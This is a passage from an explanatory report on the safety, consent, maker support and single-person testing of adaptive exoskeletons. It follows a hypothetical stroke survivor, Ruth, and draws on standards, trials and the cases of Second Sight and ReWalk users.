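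These devices fall under different safety standards depending on their purpose. ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers robots that provide services outside medicine, such as an exoskeleton that helps a healthy person lift boxes. IEC 80601-2-78, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers medical robots that support or train the movement of a patient with an impairment, such as Ruth's exoskeleton. ISO 22523 covers prosthetic limbs.

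The current edition of ISO 13482 dates from 2014. In June 2026, its replacement was a final draft awaiting approval, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), has a new chapter on wearable robots that covers loss of power, physical stress, assistive forces, and joint injuries from assistance beyond the wearer's range of motion. For most hazards, the draft deals first with inherently safe design, then added safeguards, then information for the user. It also has requirements on stopping, speed control and force control.

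The 2024 draft defines a "low-power wearable robot" as one that its user can overpower. Quite a strong exoskeleton could meet that definition for a healthy warehouse worker, but many people with a weak arm or leg couldn't overpower the same device. A maker that relies on the user's strength as a safeguard therefore has to know who will wear it.

The current edition of IEC 80601-2-78 is 1.1, which combines the 2019 text with a March 2024 amendment, according to IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2024). The original text, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2019), covers mechanical hazards, the different ways of stopping a robot, home use, and "essential performance", meaning functions whose failure would create an unacceptable risk. Its guidance includes diagrams of control shared between patient and robot, and among patient, robot and therapist. A draft revision, IEC's *Medical electrical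 equipment* (2026), would apply only to devices with some autonomy, so it would exclude a machine that just moves a joint back and forth without autonomy.

The standard also covers whether the operator understands what the robot is doing. UL (2019), a company that tests products for safety, says this "situation awareness" includes being able to predict how the robot will behave in its surroundings. IEC's 2024 amendment requires makers to consider how an operator could lose this awareness and to test dangerous situations with that in mind. The instructions must describe how the device works. All this is harder when the device learns, because a correct prediction of its behavior may be wrong a few months later.

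A maker can meet these standards without knowing how dense a particular buyer's bones are. It can set outer limits that suit the product and its intended users, but someone who has examined the buyer still has to set that person's limits.

### May a user accept more risk?

In a 1972 essay, the American disability advocate Robert Perske argued for the "dignity of risk" for people with intellectual disabilities, whose carers often protected them so much that they couldn't lead ordinary lives. His argument also applies to exoskeletons. Nobody asks skiers for a bone scan before they ski, and a woman who has used a wheelchair for ten years may think that dancing in an exoskeleton at her daughter's wedding is worth a small chance of a broken ankle.

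Avoiding the risks of an exoskeleton still leaves people with the risks they already had. Nine of the 11 fractures in the veterans' trial were unrelated to the study. About 15% of the exoskeleton group had a serious adverse event, compared with 17% of the standard-care group. In *Randomized, crossover clinical trial on the safety, feasibility, and usability*, people had 17 adverse events in 100 training sessions with an exoskeleton called ABLE, and 31 in the same number with unpowered leg braces.

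Keeping load off weak bones might do harm, since bones need load to stay strong. In *Potential Effects of an Exoskeleton-Assisted Overground Walking Program*, ten wheelchair users walked in an exoskeleton for 16 weeks, and some bone measurements rose. But there was no comparison group and the researchers used a lenient test of significance, so the benefit is possible but far from established.

All of these people walked under supervision and within the usual limits. Their results are a good reason to let more people try an exoskeleton, but they provide little evidence about what would happen if users could raise the limits.

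The best argument for fixed limits is that a user can't weigh a risk that nobody can estimate. A clinician could tell someone that about 3% of users have broken a bone, but that figure comes from patchy reports about people with very different bones, and there are no comparable figures for a 20% higher torque cap. The comparison with ordinary risky hobbies is also weaker because a skier can feel a knee starting to give way and stop, while someone without sensation may not discover an injury until days later. The comparison still has some force, because people also accept hidden risks when they smoke or sunbathe.

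Some limits also protect against events that nobody chose. Ruth can accept the risk of a strong push without accepting the risk that a software error will deliver it at the wrong moment. Other people can get hurt too, such as a companion who tries to catch her. A maker that let users switch off the limits might be tempted to blame those users for accidents that a better design would have prevented.

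These arguments apply to different limits, so one rule should not cover them all. A cap that contains faulty software should stay in place whatever the user wants, because she gains nothing from being exposed to a malfunction. Other limits protect Ruth from a risk to her own body but reduce her comfort or mobility. If she understands the risk as well as anyone can, she should normally decide whether to take it, even if her therapist would choose differently.

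### Who may widen an envelope?

The two kinds of limit can be combined by putting a personal envelope inside a wider one that the maker has tested.

| | May tighten the limits | May widen the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Learning software | Yes, and it should tell the user | Never |
| User | Yes | Within a range agreed with the clinician |
| Clinician | Yes, with an explanation | Within the maker's tested range, after examining the user and with her agreement |
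| Maker | Yes, when a new danger comes to light | Only after new tests and any approval the law requires |

The software should never widen a device's range of permitted settings, however strongly the user's answers seem to favour settings outside it. Healthy people in Ingraham and colleagues' study chose higher torques as they got used to the exoskeleton, and an algorithm that followed such a trend could raise the torque beyond what a user's bones can bear. The software could instead tell her that she often chooses the highest setting available and suggest that she discuss this with her clinician.

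Tightening a limit is usually safe, but doing it mid-step could reduce support and make the user's knee buckle. As with a return to earlier settings, the change should wait until she is seated or has other support.

An examination could cover bone density, skin, cognition and the home environment, all of which the US Department of Veterans Affairs has checked before letting a veteran with a spinal cord injury take an exoskeleton home (Betz and Jacobs, 2017, in *Exoskeletons*). The veteran must have a trained companion, and the department asks both of them for informed consent. The companion's consent matters because a fall could injure them too. A clinician could repeat the relevant checks before widening a limit, for example by ordering a new bone scan if the user requests more torque, or more frequent skin checks if the user requests longer wear.

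A wider limit should also expire. If it depends on a bone scan, it could return to its earlier value after a year unless a new scan supports it. A few months would be more sensible for someone in the first year after a spinal cord injury. The user would need plenty of warning so that the change doesn't surprise them on the stairs.

Clinicians will sometimes refuse a user's request, and they may be too cautious, since they could be blamed for a fracture but hardly ever for keeping someone from walking. A clinician who refuses should therefore have to name the injury they fear and say what evidence would change their mind. The user could then get the relevant test or ask for a second opinion. A clinician shouldn't refuse because they think the user doesn't need to walk that far, since the user decides how far to walk.

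## What does a user consent to when the device keeps changing?

Ruth and her clinician can discuss a wider limit before agreeing to it. But within its limits, a learning exoskeleton may adjust itself hundreds of times on a single walk, and Ruth may have signed only a form on the day of her fitting.

A user gives informed consent only if she has been told what she needs to know, understands it, is capable of deciding, is free from pressure, and actually agrees. US law deals mostly with disclosure. Saver and Saver (2026), in *Neural Implants*, explain that a clinician who implants an approved device must generally disclose its important foreseeable risks and the reasonable alternatives. Some courts judge the disclosure by what a reasonable patient would want to know, and others by what a reasonable doctor would have said. Participants in a clinical trial must also be told that the device is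 experimental.

Signing a consent form once works fairly well for a device that stays the same. But if the device adapts, neither Ruth nor the maker can list the settings it will have next year, because they depend partly on how she walks until then. Kellmeyer, Cochrane and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices on the Autonomy and Accountability* that even the engineer can't fully predict what such a system will do.

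Ruth doesn't need the full list. She can agree to bounds on what the device does, such as a peak push between 8 and 12 newton-metres, without knowing how the software works. But she still wouldn't know what happens if the maker replaces that software. In *Five questions every neurosurgeon should ask before implanting an AI-enabled neural device*, Tavallaii, Di Ieva and DeGaetano imagine a patient whose brain stimulator has had two updates in the 18 months since surgery, so it no longer runs the version on the consent form. They want consent forms to distinguish the device from its algorithm, because the patient is agreeing to both.

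### Evidence from implants

Much of the research on this problem concerns closed-loop implants, which sense activity in the body and adjust their stimulation in response. *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology* (Haag, Starke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 66 clinical studies published up to November 2023. Only one included a dedicated assessment of ethical issues. Most reported that participants had given consent, but only five examined how participants decided whether to take part. In one of those five, the consent discussions lasted ten months before surgery.

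The review covers what researchers published, and a surgeon may have had long, careful conversations with patients without reporting them in a paper about seizures. The review is therefore better evidence that few researchers study consent than that patients consented badly.

Patients seem to lose track of what they agreed to. Saver and Saver describe a study of people who had received implants in trials. About a third couldn't recall any discussion of post-trial access to the device, only days or weeks after the consent conversation. They may have forgotten, or nobody may have explained it clearly. Either way, Saver and Saver think a single form is unlikely to be enough and that people need several conversations on specific topics.

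It is uncertain how much of this applies to Ruth. Of the 66 studies, 59 tested stimulators for the brain or the vagus nerve, and only a few involved limbs. Removing an implant takes surgery, and brain stimulation may affect mood or the sense of identity. Ruth can take her exoskeleton off, and she would probably feel a large change in its push. But a bad change could make her fall, and if she has spent months learning to walk with the device, taking it off won't return her to where she started.

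The two kinds of device are most alike in that their software changes after the user has agreed to it, their data may go to the maker, and they can become useless if the maker stops supporting them. Saver and Saver also warn against overstating how exceptional neural implants are, because other treatments have many of the same problems.

### What each change asks of the user

Different changes need different kinds of permission.

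| Change | Consent in advance | Notice | Confirmation at the time | Refusing or going back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small automatic changes | Yes, to a stated range | Occasional summary | Only after a large total drift | Pause learning or restore old settings |
| New tuning session | To the general method | Before each session | To start, and again to keep the result | Stop at any point |
| Software update | For urgent safety repairs only | Always | For everything else | Keep the old version for a stated period |
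| New goal for the software | No | Always | Yes, after a conversation | Keep the old goal |
| Use of data to train other devices | Separately from consent to the device | For each new purpose | For each new purpose | Withdraw without losing any help |

If a controller like Song and Kang's asked Ruth to confirm every small change, she would get more than 800 requests in an hour of walking. She can agree to a range instead, but small changes can add up. A push that grew by 0.1 newton-metres a week would be about 5 newton-metres stronger after a year, and she might never notice.

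The software should therefore compare today's push with the last one she approved, not with last week's. It could ask her when the difference reaches 2 newton-metres, slightly more than the typical variation in one person's choices in Ingraham and colleagues' study. At that rate of drift, it would ask her two or three times a year.

A new tuning session is easier for Ruth to notice, because the settings vary widely during it. Agreeing to start a session doesn't mean agreeing to keep the resulting setting, which may turn out worse, as it did for one man in Welker and colleagues' study. Before deciding whether to keep it, Ruth could walk with the old and new settings without knowing which is which.

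An update from the maker can change everything, possibly overnight. A regulator's approval of the update doesn't count as Ruth's consent. The notice should describe the effect on her walking, for instance that the push will start earlier on stairs, because she can't tell from "performance improvements" what will change. Knowing the date of an update would also help her spot a fault. Tavallaii and colleagues consider the most dangerous failure to be one in which the device gradually gets worse and neither doctor nor patient notices for months. If Ruth knows her software was updated the day before she started tripping, she has a reason to suspect the update.

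A user has a strong claim to refuse an update that only changes how the device feels. Her claim is weaker if the update fixes a fault that could make her fall, or a security hole that could let a stranger take control of the device. Makers often put both kinds of change in one update, so she has to accept the new feel to get the fix.

Letting users accept or refuse every change separately would be impractical. Ten optional changes would give 1,024 possible versions of the software, and the maker would have to know that each was safe. It would be more realistic to release safety repairs separately from all other changes and promise to support the old version for, say, two years. If Ruth refused a safety repair, the maker might have to disable the affected function. It should warn her beforehand and never disable the function while she is out walking.

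A new goal needs the most discussion because it may barely change the settings. Suppose Ruth bought the exoskeleton to stop tripping, and the maker later has the software minimize energy use instead. The push might stay within her agreed range while her foot clears the ground by less. The new goal might even suit the maker, for example by reducing battery replacements under warranty. Some users do care about batteries. In a study that Haag and colleagues reviewed, one patient chose not to turn on a tremor implant because replacing its battery would require surgery, but there the patient made the trade-off, not the maker.

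Sharing data is a separate decision, since its use may not affect Ruth's device at all. She has a good reason to share hers, because so few recordings of stroke survivors exist that hers could noticeably improve devices for people who walk as she does. The risks are harder to judge. The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, generally covers information that healthcare providers, insurers and some of their business associates handle. Saver and Saver warn that HIPAA may not cover data an implant generates for its maker, and the same could be true of an exoskeleton's data.

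Tavallaii and colleagues add that a maker may re-analyse old recordings years later with much better software. Recordings of Ruth's walking might then reveal an illness that nobody could have detected when she signed. Processing all the data inside the device would protect her better, but according to one study in Haag and colleagues' review, this limits how much the device can record and compute. Only six of the 66 studies specifically addressed patient privacy.

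If Ruth withdraws her permission, the maker can delete her recordings, but it can't easily remove what a neural network has already learned from them. The maker should tell her this on the form before she agrees. And because her device doesn't need her to share recordings in order to work, it should help her just as much if she refuses.

### How often should a device ask?

A device that keeps asking permission may wear its user out until she says yes to everything. Suppose Ruth's exoskeleton asked for permission 20 times a day, and she would want to refuse one request in a thousand. On average, she would go 50 days before seeing a request she wanted to refuse, and by then she would hardly be reading them.

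People don't want to confirm every action a device takes. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place*, interviewed four people in their 70s and 80s about robotic furniture, including a cabinet with motorised drawers and a cart for carrying things. After seeing videos of the furniture, participants often wanted it to check with them before closing a drawer or moving. But all four wanted the cart to come by itself when their hands were full. None of them had lived with the furniture, so the interviews can't show whether they would still want to confirm each drawer closing after six months.

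Some people may prefer very few prompts. Kellmeyer and colleagues cite interviews with people with epilepsy, whose acceptance of an implant that detects and treats seizures depended on whether it disrupted their daily routine. Kellmeyer and colleagues infer that someone repeatedly interrupted by warnings might prefer the implant to act without telling them. But without warnings, that person would lose the chance to take precautions, such as getting down from a ladder.

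Asking users to approve every change would tire them, but that doesn't justify having them sign once for all future changes. Ruth could choose to hear about routine changes once a month, or never. The maker should still ask her about a new goal for the device, because when she said she didn't want to be bothered, she was thinking of a device that did what she had bought it for.

A monthly summary may go unread too. But because Ruth wears the device, she can walk to the corner and back with the old setting and then with the new one, and she may learn more from that than from a page of text. She won't learn whether the new setting will slowly overwork her hip, so some changes still need a clinician's advice.

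The way a device asks for consent also matters. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue that even well-informed people may not be able to decide freely about a social robot, because they react to it as if it were alive even when they know it isn't. They cite a robot that got people to help it for nearly 30% longer by using a script suited to their cultural background. Ruth's exoskeleton has no face, but its phone app could have a friendly voice that sounds disappointed when she says no. Refusing a change should be as easy as accepting it, and if she doesn't answer, the settings should stay as they are.

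### When the user's capacity varies

Ruth may be able to choose between two settings but not to follow an explanation of data sharing, and after a bad night she may manage neither. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, allows for this. The test is whether a person can understand the information relevant to a particular decision, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate a choice. Others must take all practicable steps to help Ruth decide before they conclude that she can't.

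In supported decision-making, someone the user trusts helps her understand the options and express her choice, but she makes the decision. This suits adaptive devices quite well because most changes can wait. Ruth's sister could go through the question with her in the morning, when she is less tired, using pictures and a short trial of each setting. They could repeat it the next day, and if Ruth gives different answers, the device can keep its current settings while they try again. If the current settings become dangerous, her clinician should reduce the push or stop the device straight away.

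Some people can't make such a decision even with help. Kellmeyer and colleagues note that a person who can't initiate or fully explain an action may still be able to assent or dissent. If a man with dementia pulls at the straps and tries to get away, his carer should stop the exoskeleton and take it off once he is safely seated, even if his legal representative has signed a consent form. He may only be uncomfortable that day, so the carer can offer it again later.

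One study in Haag and colleagues' review tested people's ability to decide and excluded some of them. This protects people from joining a trial they can't assess. But if every trial did this, device makers would learn little about users with memory or attention problems, which are common after a stroke.

Therapists and carers may hold the controls even when the user can decide for herself. *Distribution of Responsibility During the Usage of AI-Based Exoskeletons* (Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues, 2024) describes AiBle, a project to develop an arm exoskeleton for stroke patients. Its software sends the therapist measurements and suggestions about the exercises. The therapist discusses them with the patient, then makes the final decision with the patient's approval. Zhang and colleagues ask who should decide if the therapist and patient disagree, but leave the question open.

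When a patient and therapist disagree, whoever holds the controls will usually decide. The patient's approval means more if the software won't apply a harder exercise until the patient confirms it. The therapist should still be able to stop the robot or make it gentler immediately.

At home, Ruth's husband might turn up the exoskeleton's push because she walks too slowly for him, or turn it down because he is afraid she will fall. She should choose which settings he may change, and be able to see his changes and withdraw his access. He shouldn't need her permission to stop the device in an emergency. If she expects her memory to get worse, she can write down now who should make these choices later and what she wants the exoskeleton to do for her.

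### When the maker stops helping

Ruth's right to refuse an update gives her little protection if the maker can stop supporting the version she has. More than 350 blind people had a retinal implant called the Argus II, which gave them a crude form of vision. Its maker, Second Sight, advertised the "capacity for future hardware and software upgrades" on its website, according to BBC's *Bionic eyes*.

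The reporters who broke the story describe what happened next in Science Friday's *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark* (2022). In July 2019 the company wrote to users that it would stop making the implant but would support it for years. In March 2020 it ran out of money and laid off most of its staff without telling users. One user, Ross Doerr, heard rumours and rang his therapist at the company, who had just lost her job and told him that he wouldn't get his upgrades. Later he couldn't get the company to tell his dentist whether an X-ray was safe.

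Another user lost his artificial vision when the external video unit broke, but other patients and doctors helped him find spare parts. Nobody could repair the implants. Terry Byland, who has one in each eye, said the staff had tried their best until the funding ran out.

The business has since changed hands repeatedly. Koff (2026), in *Orion Cortical Implant Finds Yet Another Home*, reports that Cortigent, the company that inherited Second Sight's technology, planned to merge with a firm that used to sell conferencing equipment. Both companies faced substantial doubt about whether they could stay in business. A user who agreed to share data with Second Sight could hardly have foreseen sharing it with these companies, so users should get a new chance to refuse when the business is sold.

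A maker can also withdraw support while it is still in business. A racing fall in 2009 paralysed the jockey Michael Straight from the chest down. He took a ReWalk exoskeleton home in 2015 and used it two or three times a week. In June 2024 the watch that controlled it stopped working. According to the Sun Journal, the maker, now called Lifeward, told him it no longer repaired devices more than five years old. "It was like being paralyzed all over again," Straight said. He spent three months asking for help and looking for the part himself.

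Lifeward sent Straight a new watch after a local television station covered the story. Its chief executive, Larry Jasinski, apologised and explained that the FDA had approved the device for five years of use. That is a reasonable argument for not repairing an old frame or motor, which could fail while someone is standing in the device, but a poor one for refusing to replace a watch. Jasinski implicitly accepted this when he said the repair had no material effect on the machine's structure. He encouraged Straight to buy a newer model, which cost about $100,000. Medicare had begun to pay 80% of the price of such devices, but not for people whose spinal injuries were as high as Straight's.

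Warning people on the consent form that support may end could protect the company more than the user. Saver and Saver explain that if a provider discloses a risk and the patient accepts it, the provider has generally met its duty of informed consent. They also find that negligence claims are hard to win, partly because limited support after an implant is the norm and courts usually judge care by professional custom.

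### Remedies and their costs

No single remedy would have helped both groups of users, because Second Sight ran out of money, while Lifeward could have repaired Straight's exoskeleton but at first refused. For implants in trials, Saver and Saver recommend planning for the end of the study and putting money in escrow, where a third party holds it for the participants. A similar fund for devices on sale could pay for parts and technicians after a bankruptcy. For example, supporting 350 users for five years at $2,000 each per year would cost $3.5 million. A large company could afford that, but a small one might never get its device to market. Saver and Saver worry that lawmakers could deter companies in this way if they single out neural implants for special rules.

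Access to parts, manuals and software would have been more useful to Straight. Software matters because a company can lock a working device. Saver and Saver describe a headache implant whose maker, Autonomic Technologies, halted its trials in 2019. More than 700 people wanted to keep using the implant, but the company wouldn't let them adjust the protected software it needed. They got access only after another company bought the rights.

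Giving everyone access to all the parts and repair tools would be risky, since a badly repaired motor could break somebody's leg. A maker could sell watches, batteries and straps to any user, and give motor parts and software tools only to trained technicians. The maker would still have to write the manuals, and courts would have to decide who was liable for a bad repair.

Saver and Saver also propose interoperability standards, so that equipment from different makers can work together. If exoskeletons shared a standard connection for batteries and controllers, Straight might have bought a replacement from a competitor. But a standard set too early could hold back better designs. Their other proposals include a registry, which could help someone find and warn users when a company fails. It would need steady funding and would hold yet more data about those users.

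The cheapest measure is for the maker to tell buyers how long it promises to supply repairs, parts and security updates. If it promises five years, a $100,000 exoskeleton could cost as much as $20,000 a year. Ruth should know that before she spends months learning to walk in it.

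## How can anyone test that a device suits one person?

Before Ruth spends months learning to walk in an exoskeleton, she will want to know whether it helps her in particular. She can't learn that from a trial on other people, even a large and careful one. If a device adds 20 minutes to the daily walking of half its users and cuts 20 minutes from the other half's, the average change is zero even though the device affected every user.

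Something like this may have happened with the Myosuit, a 5.5 kg suit with cables that help to straighten the hips and knees. In *Effect of an exosuit on daily life gait performance*, Visch, Groen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people with incomplete spinal cord injuries to training and six weeks at home, with or without the suit. Among the 32 people they analysed, the suit group walked nine more minutes a day than the other group, after adjustment for each group's starting level. The 95% confidence interval ran from 6 minutes less to 25 minutes more. That range includes the gain of about 4.5 minutes that the researchers had planned the trial to detect, so the trial can't rule out a useful average benefit.

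The changes varied more in the suit group than in the control group, and some people improved while others got worse. Visch and colleagues suggest that the suit may help a subset of users, but age, level of injury, feeling in the legs and several other traits did not predict who would improve. Some of those who improved may just have had a good few weeks, since people walk more in some weeks than in others even without a device. To tell whether the suit helped a particular person, someone has to repeat the comparison on that person.

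### Trials on a single person

In an N-of-1 trial, one person tries two treatments several times each, usually in random order. The aim is to find which works better for that person, according to *Understanding heterogeneity of responses to, and optimizing clinical efficacy of, exercise training*, the summary of a US National Institutes of Health workshop. *The N-of-1 Trials and where to use them in Rheumatology* explains that repetition guards against a chance result. Because the same person tries both treatments, differences between people don't affect the comparison.

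A trial of Ruth's exoskeleton could go like this.

1. Her clinician switches off learning, so that neither setting changes during the trial.
2. Software draws up ten pairs of walks, each with one walk on Ruth's personalised setting and one on a good generic setting. The personalised setting comes first in five pairs and second in the other five, in random sequence.
3. Ruth walks for two minutes with each setting and says which she prefers. Neither she nor the person asking knows which is which.
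4. After the tenth pair, the software reveals the order and counts how often she picked the personalised setting.

If she has no preference, each answer is like a coin toss, and all 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sequences of answers are equally likely. In 45 of them she picks the personalised setting exactly eight times, in 10 she picks it nine times, and in 1 she picks it all ten times. The probability of eight or more is therefore 56/1,024, or 5.5%, and that of nine or more is 11/1,024, or about 1%.

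Eight out of ten is fair evidence that Ruth prefers her own setting. But if a clinic gave this test to 100 people with no preference, about five would score eight or more by luck.

A lower score doesn't show that the two settings suit her equally well. If she prefers her own setting but picks it only 70% of the time because the difference is slight, she would score eight or more in only 38% of such trials. With 20 pairs and a pass mark of 14, she would pass 61% of the time, while someone with no preference would pass 5.8% of the time. Testing 20 pairs would take 80 minutes of walking, so she would need to spread it over several days.

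The same design works with a measurement instead of a preference, such as how far Ruth's foot clears the ground. Some benefits show up only in daily life, and testing for those requires longer periods. Ruth could wear the exoskeleton for one week out of every two, chosen at random, and count the minutes she walks each week. Five such pairs would take ten weeks. If the exoskeleton made no difference, the probability that she would walk more with it in all five pairs would be 1/32, or about 3%.

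Single-person trials suit chronic, stable conditions, according to *Daily socket comfort in transtibial amputee with a vacuum-assisted suspension system*, a protocol for a set of such trials on people with below-knee amputations. A ten-year-old amputation fits that description better than a month-old stroke, because a recent stroke patient may improve whichever device setting she uses. This design also can't show whether a course of therapy helped someone recover, since she can't unlearn what she learned before the next trial period.

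Researchers can also combine many single-person trials to estimate an average effect, which, according to the socket protocol, takes a fraction of the participants needed in a conventional trial. Hawksworth, Chatters and colleagues (2024) add in *A methodological review of randomised n-of-1 trials* that the design may help with rare conditions, where few patients are available. It could therefore be useful for people with an unusual gait.

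### Blinding someone who can feel the torque

Drug researchers can give people two pills that look identical, but Ruth will notice if one setting pushes harder than the other. The experimenter can only hide which setting the software chose for her. That is still worth doing, because she may judge a setting more favorably if she knows it was chosen for her.

*Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis* describes a trial in which participants knew which device they had. Researchers randomly assigned 161 veterans to use a wheelchair alone or a wheelchair plus an exoskeleton at home for four months. The exoskeleton group and their companions reported more overall improvement than the wheelchair-only group at every stage, but the groups did not differ significantly on the main measures of mental health, physical health and body fat. The veterans may have felt a real benefit that those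 measures missed, or they may have reported improvement because they were glad to get the exoskeleton.

If Ruth has worn her personalised setting for weeks, she will soon recognise it even without a label, and she may prefer it because it is familiar. She could practise equally with both settings beforehand. The experimenter could also match their peak torque, so that she can't identify hers by its strength. Asking her afterwards to guess which setting was hers partly checks whether the blinding worked. If she guesses no better than chance, it did. If she guesses well, she may have recognised her setting, or she may have liked one setting and assumed it was hers.

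Assessors can sometimes be blinded even when users can't. In the veterans' trial, the assessors did not know who had an exoskeleton. In the Myosuit trial, however, one researcher handled both the random assignment and all the assessments. Visch and colleagues point out that this would probably have favoured the suit, which still showed no significant benefit.

Clinicians can also judge a setting without knowing what it is. Shepherd and Rouse (2020), in *Comparing preference of ankle–foot stiffness in below-knee amputees and prosthetists*, had seven people walk on a prosthetic foot set to a random stiffness while several prosthetists watched. After each trial, the user and the prosthetists separately indicated whether they wanted the foot stiffer or softer. Ruth and her therapist could do the same with her exoskeleton to find out whether they really disagree before either influences the other.

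A short blinded test may still be a poor predictor of what someone will prefer at home. *A patient-centered ‘test-drive’ strategy for ankle-foot orthosis prescription* is a protocol for a trial comparing people's preferences among ankle braces in brief laboratory tests with their preferences after longer use in the community. *Assessing the effects of prosthetic foot stiffness and foot preference* describes a similar trial in which people take home each of three prosthetic feet for a week, in random order. If laboratory and home preferences often differ, ten pairs on a treadmill won't settle which setting Ruth should use at home.

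### Practice and tiredness

Whatever people try last has an unfair advantage, because they have had more practice by then. In *The impact of gait pattern personalization*, participants rated the personalised pattern no better than the standard one, but it would have looked like a success if it had always come last.

Ruth's setting should come first in exactly half the pairs. Then, if she always picked the second walk, she would choose her own setting in only five of the ten pairs, and testers would not mistake her habit for a preference for that setting.

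Even with a balanced order, the best setting can change as Ruth learns to use the device, so she should repeat the test after some weeks of practice. A strong push can also make the next setting feel weaker than it is, so she could judge only the last minute of each walk.

Tiredness has the opposite effect. By the eighth pair, Ruth may be dragging her foot with any setting, or answering at random because she wants to sit down. Baek and colleagues list fatigue and session length among the limits on how much data anyone can collect from one user. Testing two or three pairs a day, with rests, would be slower but give better answers.

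### Tests for the five kinds of deference

Each thing a device should defer to needs its own test. A preference trial, for example, can't show whether the exoskeleton will stop when Ruth tells it to.

| What the device should defer to | A test with Ruth | Existing measures |
|---|---|---|
| Her body | She walks for half an hour, rates her comfort, and lets someone check her skin | Comfort ratings, skin checks, forces between robot and leg |
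| Her intention | She starts, turns and slows down at unplanned moments while someone counts the device's mistakes | Error in estimating gait phase, share of movements recognised |
| Her preferences | The software predicts answers that it has not used for training | Accuracy on held-back answers |
| Her command to stop | She gives the command at random points in the stride, and someone records how long the device takes and whether she keeps her balance | Stopping on command |
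| Her decisions about change | After the device adapts, she repeats the other tests on old and new tasks, then restores her earlier settings | Accuracy lost on earlier speeds and slopes |

Measures of how accurately a device recognises its user's intentions can mislead, because an average can obscure rare, serious mistakes. A device that recognises 96% of movements may be excellent if the other 4% are slightly late steps, but dangerous if they include attempts to sit down that it mistakes for walking.

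Baek and colleagues tested their preference models on answers they had held back from training. It would also be worth testing whether a model trained on someone else's answers predicts Ruth's just as well.

Saha's FDA slides, *Powered Exoskeletons Regulatory Background*, list a pilot study that used stopping on command as a secondary outcome, along with turning and walking on different surfaces. US rules also require makers to test commands and safeguards in simulated use under worst-case conditions. A device can be stopped thousands of times on a test stand, but that won't reveal whether Ruth stumbles when it stops, so she also needs to try it in a harness.

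The measure in the last row comes from Song and Kang's experiment. The tester would save a copy of the software before it adapts, then compare that copy with the adapted version on everything Ruth does, including tasks she hasn't done lately. The tester should also check that the settings have stayed within the range she agreed to.

### How much harm can a small trial rule out?

Suppose that Ruth gives the stop command 20 times and the device stops safely every time. It could still be quite unreliable. If p is the chance of failure on each attempt, the chance of no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p for which this falls to 5%:

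(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

For 20 attempts, the exact limit is 14%. To bring it down to 1%, she would have to stop safely about 300 times.

The same arithmetic applies to injuries. The FDA summary for Atalante X, Wandercraft's exoskeleton for rehabilitation centres, as republished by Innolitics, describes two trials with 21 spinal-injury patients. It reports 24 adverse events, mostly minor skin lesions and none serious. With so few patients, the true risk of a serious event could still be as high as 13% per patient.

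The summary also mentions 560 sessions of routine use by 40 spinal-injury patients, but the statement that no event was serious covers only the two trials. If those 560 sessions had also led to no serious events, the upper limit on the risk of one would be about 0.5% per session. Someone who used the device five days a week, or 260 times a year, could then have up to 1.4 serious events a year.

A later study, *Retrospective safety evaluation of the atalante exoskeleton in a clinical setting* (Previnaire, Baillet and colleagues, 2026), provides a firmer basis for almost the same calculation. It draws on the records of 546 sessions with 33 patients with high spinal injuries at three French centres. One patient had a minor problem (dizziness, fatigue and low blood pressure after three sessions in a row), and nobody had a serious one. The upper limit for serious events is again about 0.5% per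 session, or 1.4 a year. Wandercraft sponsored the study.

Previnaire and colleagues give their own interval for adverse events of any kind, from −0.56% to 1.81% per session, although a rate can't be negative. The lower limit fell below zero because they averaged the patients' individual rates and put a symmetrical interval around the average, which works badly when nearly every patient's rate is zero.

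Even the better limit may be too low, because it treats 546 sessions as 546 separate chances of harm. Patients did between 1 and 79 sessions each, and someone with strong bones who has walked safely 78 times will probably do so again. Counting the 33 patients instead gives an upper limit of about 9% per patient. Previnaire and colleagues cite a figure from earlier research that 3.4% of patients broke a bone. At that rate, there would still be a 32% chance of no fractures among 33 people.

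A larger sample doesn't help if it leaves out the people who were injured. A 2025 FDA summary for Atalante X cites more than 978 patients in routine use, but it includes only those who completed at least three sessions and doesn't report how many adverse events they had. Such a record might omit someone injured while first standing up, as happened in the veterans' trial.

A count of zero also depends on who the patients are and how carefully researchers look. In two studies of EksoNR, another exoskeleton, 49 patients with brain injuries had no reported adverse events, according to Innolitics. Another Innolitics record lists five among 43 stroke patients in Wandercraft's earlier studies, compared with 24 among the company's 21 spinal-injury patients. Spinal injuries often leave people with vulnerable skin they can't feel, which may explain much of the difference. Researchers may also differ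 in whether they record every red mark.

Atalante X patients walk in a rehabilitation centre with a trained operator and a safety rail or similar system, so their record provides little evidence about Eve, Wandercraft's home exoskeleton. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) lists three registered trials for Eve. Wandercraft's announcement (2026) and Kessler Foundation (2026), which ran one of the study's three sites, both report that participants met the main targets for walking and daily activities. Neither gives the number of participants or adverse events, so an outsider can't use them to calculate a limit on the rate of adverse events.

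To show with 95% confidence that serious events happen in fewer than one session in 10,000, a maker would need about 30,000 sessions without a serious event. No trial on Ruth alone could include that many. She can find out by herself which setting she likes, but to judge the risk of rare injuries she has to rely on complete records from many other users.

### Months at home

People often use exoskeletons much less at home than in supervised studies. The home users in *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis* averaged about 4,300 to 6,200 steps a month, compared with roughly 17,000 in an earlier supervised study. They reported using the device for an average of 86 minutes a week, for about eight of a possible sixteen weeks. The pandemic interrupted the trial, and only 45 of the 78 people in the exoskeleton group finished it. The researchers suspect that people walked too little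 to improve their health.

People often left the exoskeleton unused for practical reasons. Of the 403 reasons reported, 177 were the lack of an available companion. Eve doesn't require crutches, but its users still need a trained companion, so they may well have the same problem.

Use was more regular in a shorter study. van Dijsseldonk, van Nes and colleagues (2020), in *Exoskeleton home and community use in people with complete spinal cord injury*, gave 14 people a ReWalk with no rules about how often to use it. The participants used it on a median of 9 days out of 16. Sixteen days is too short to show whether they would have kept using it once the novelty wore off.

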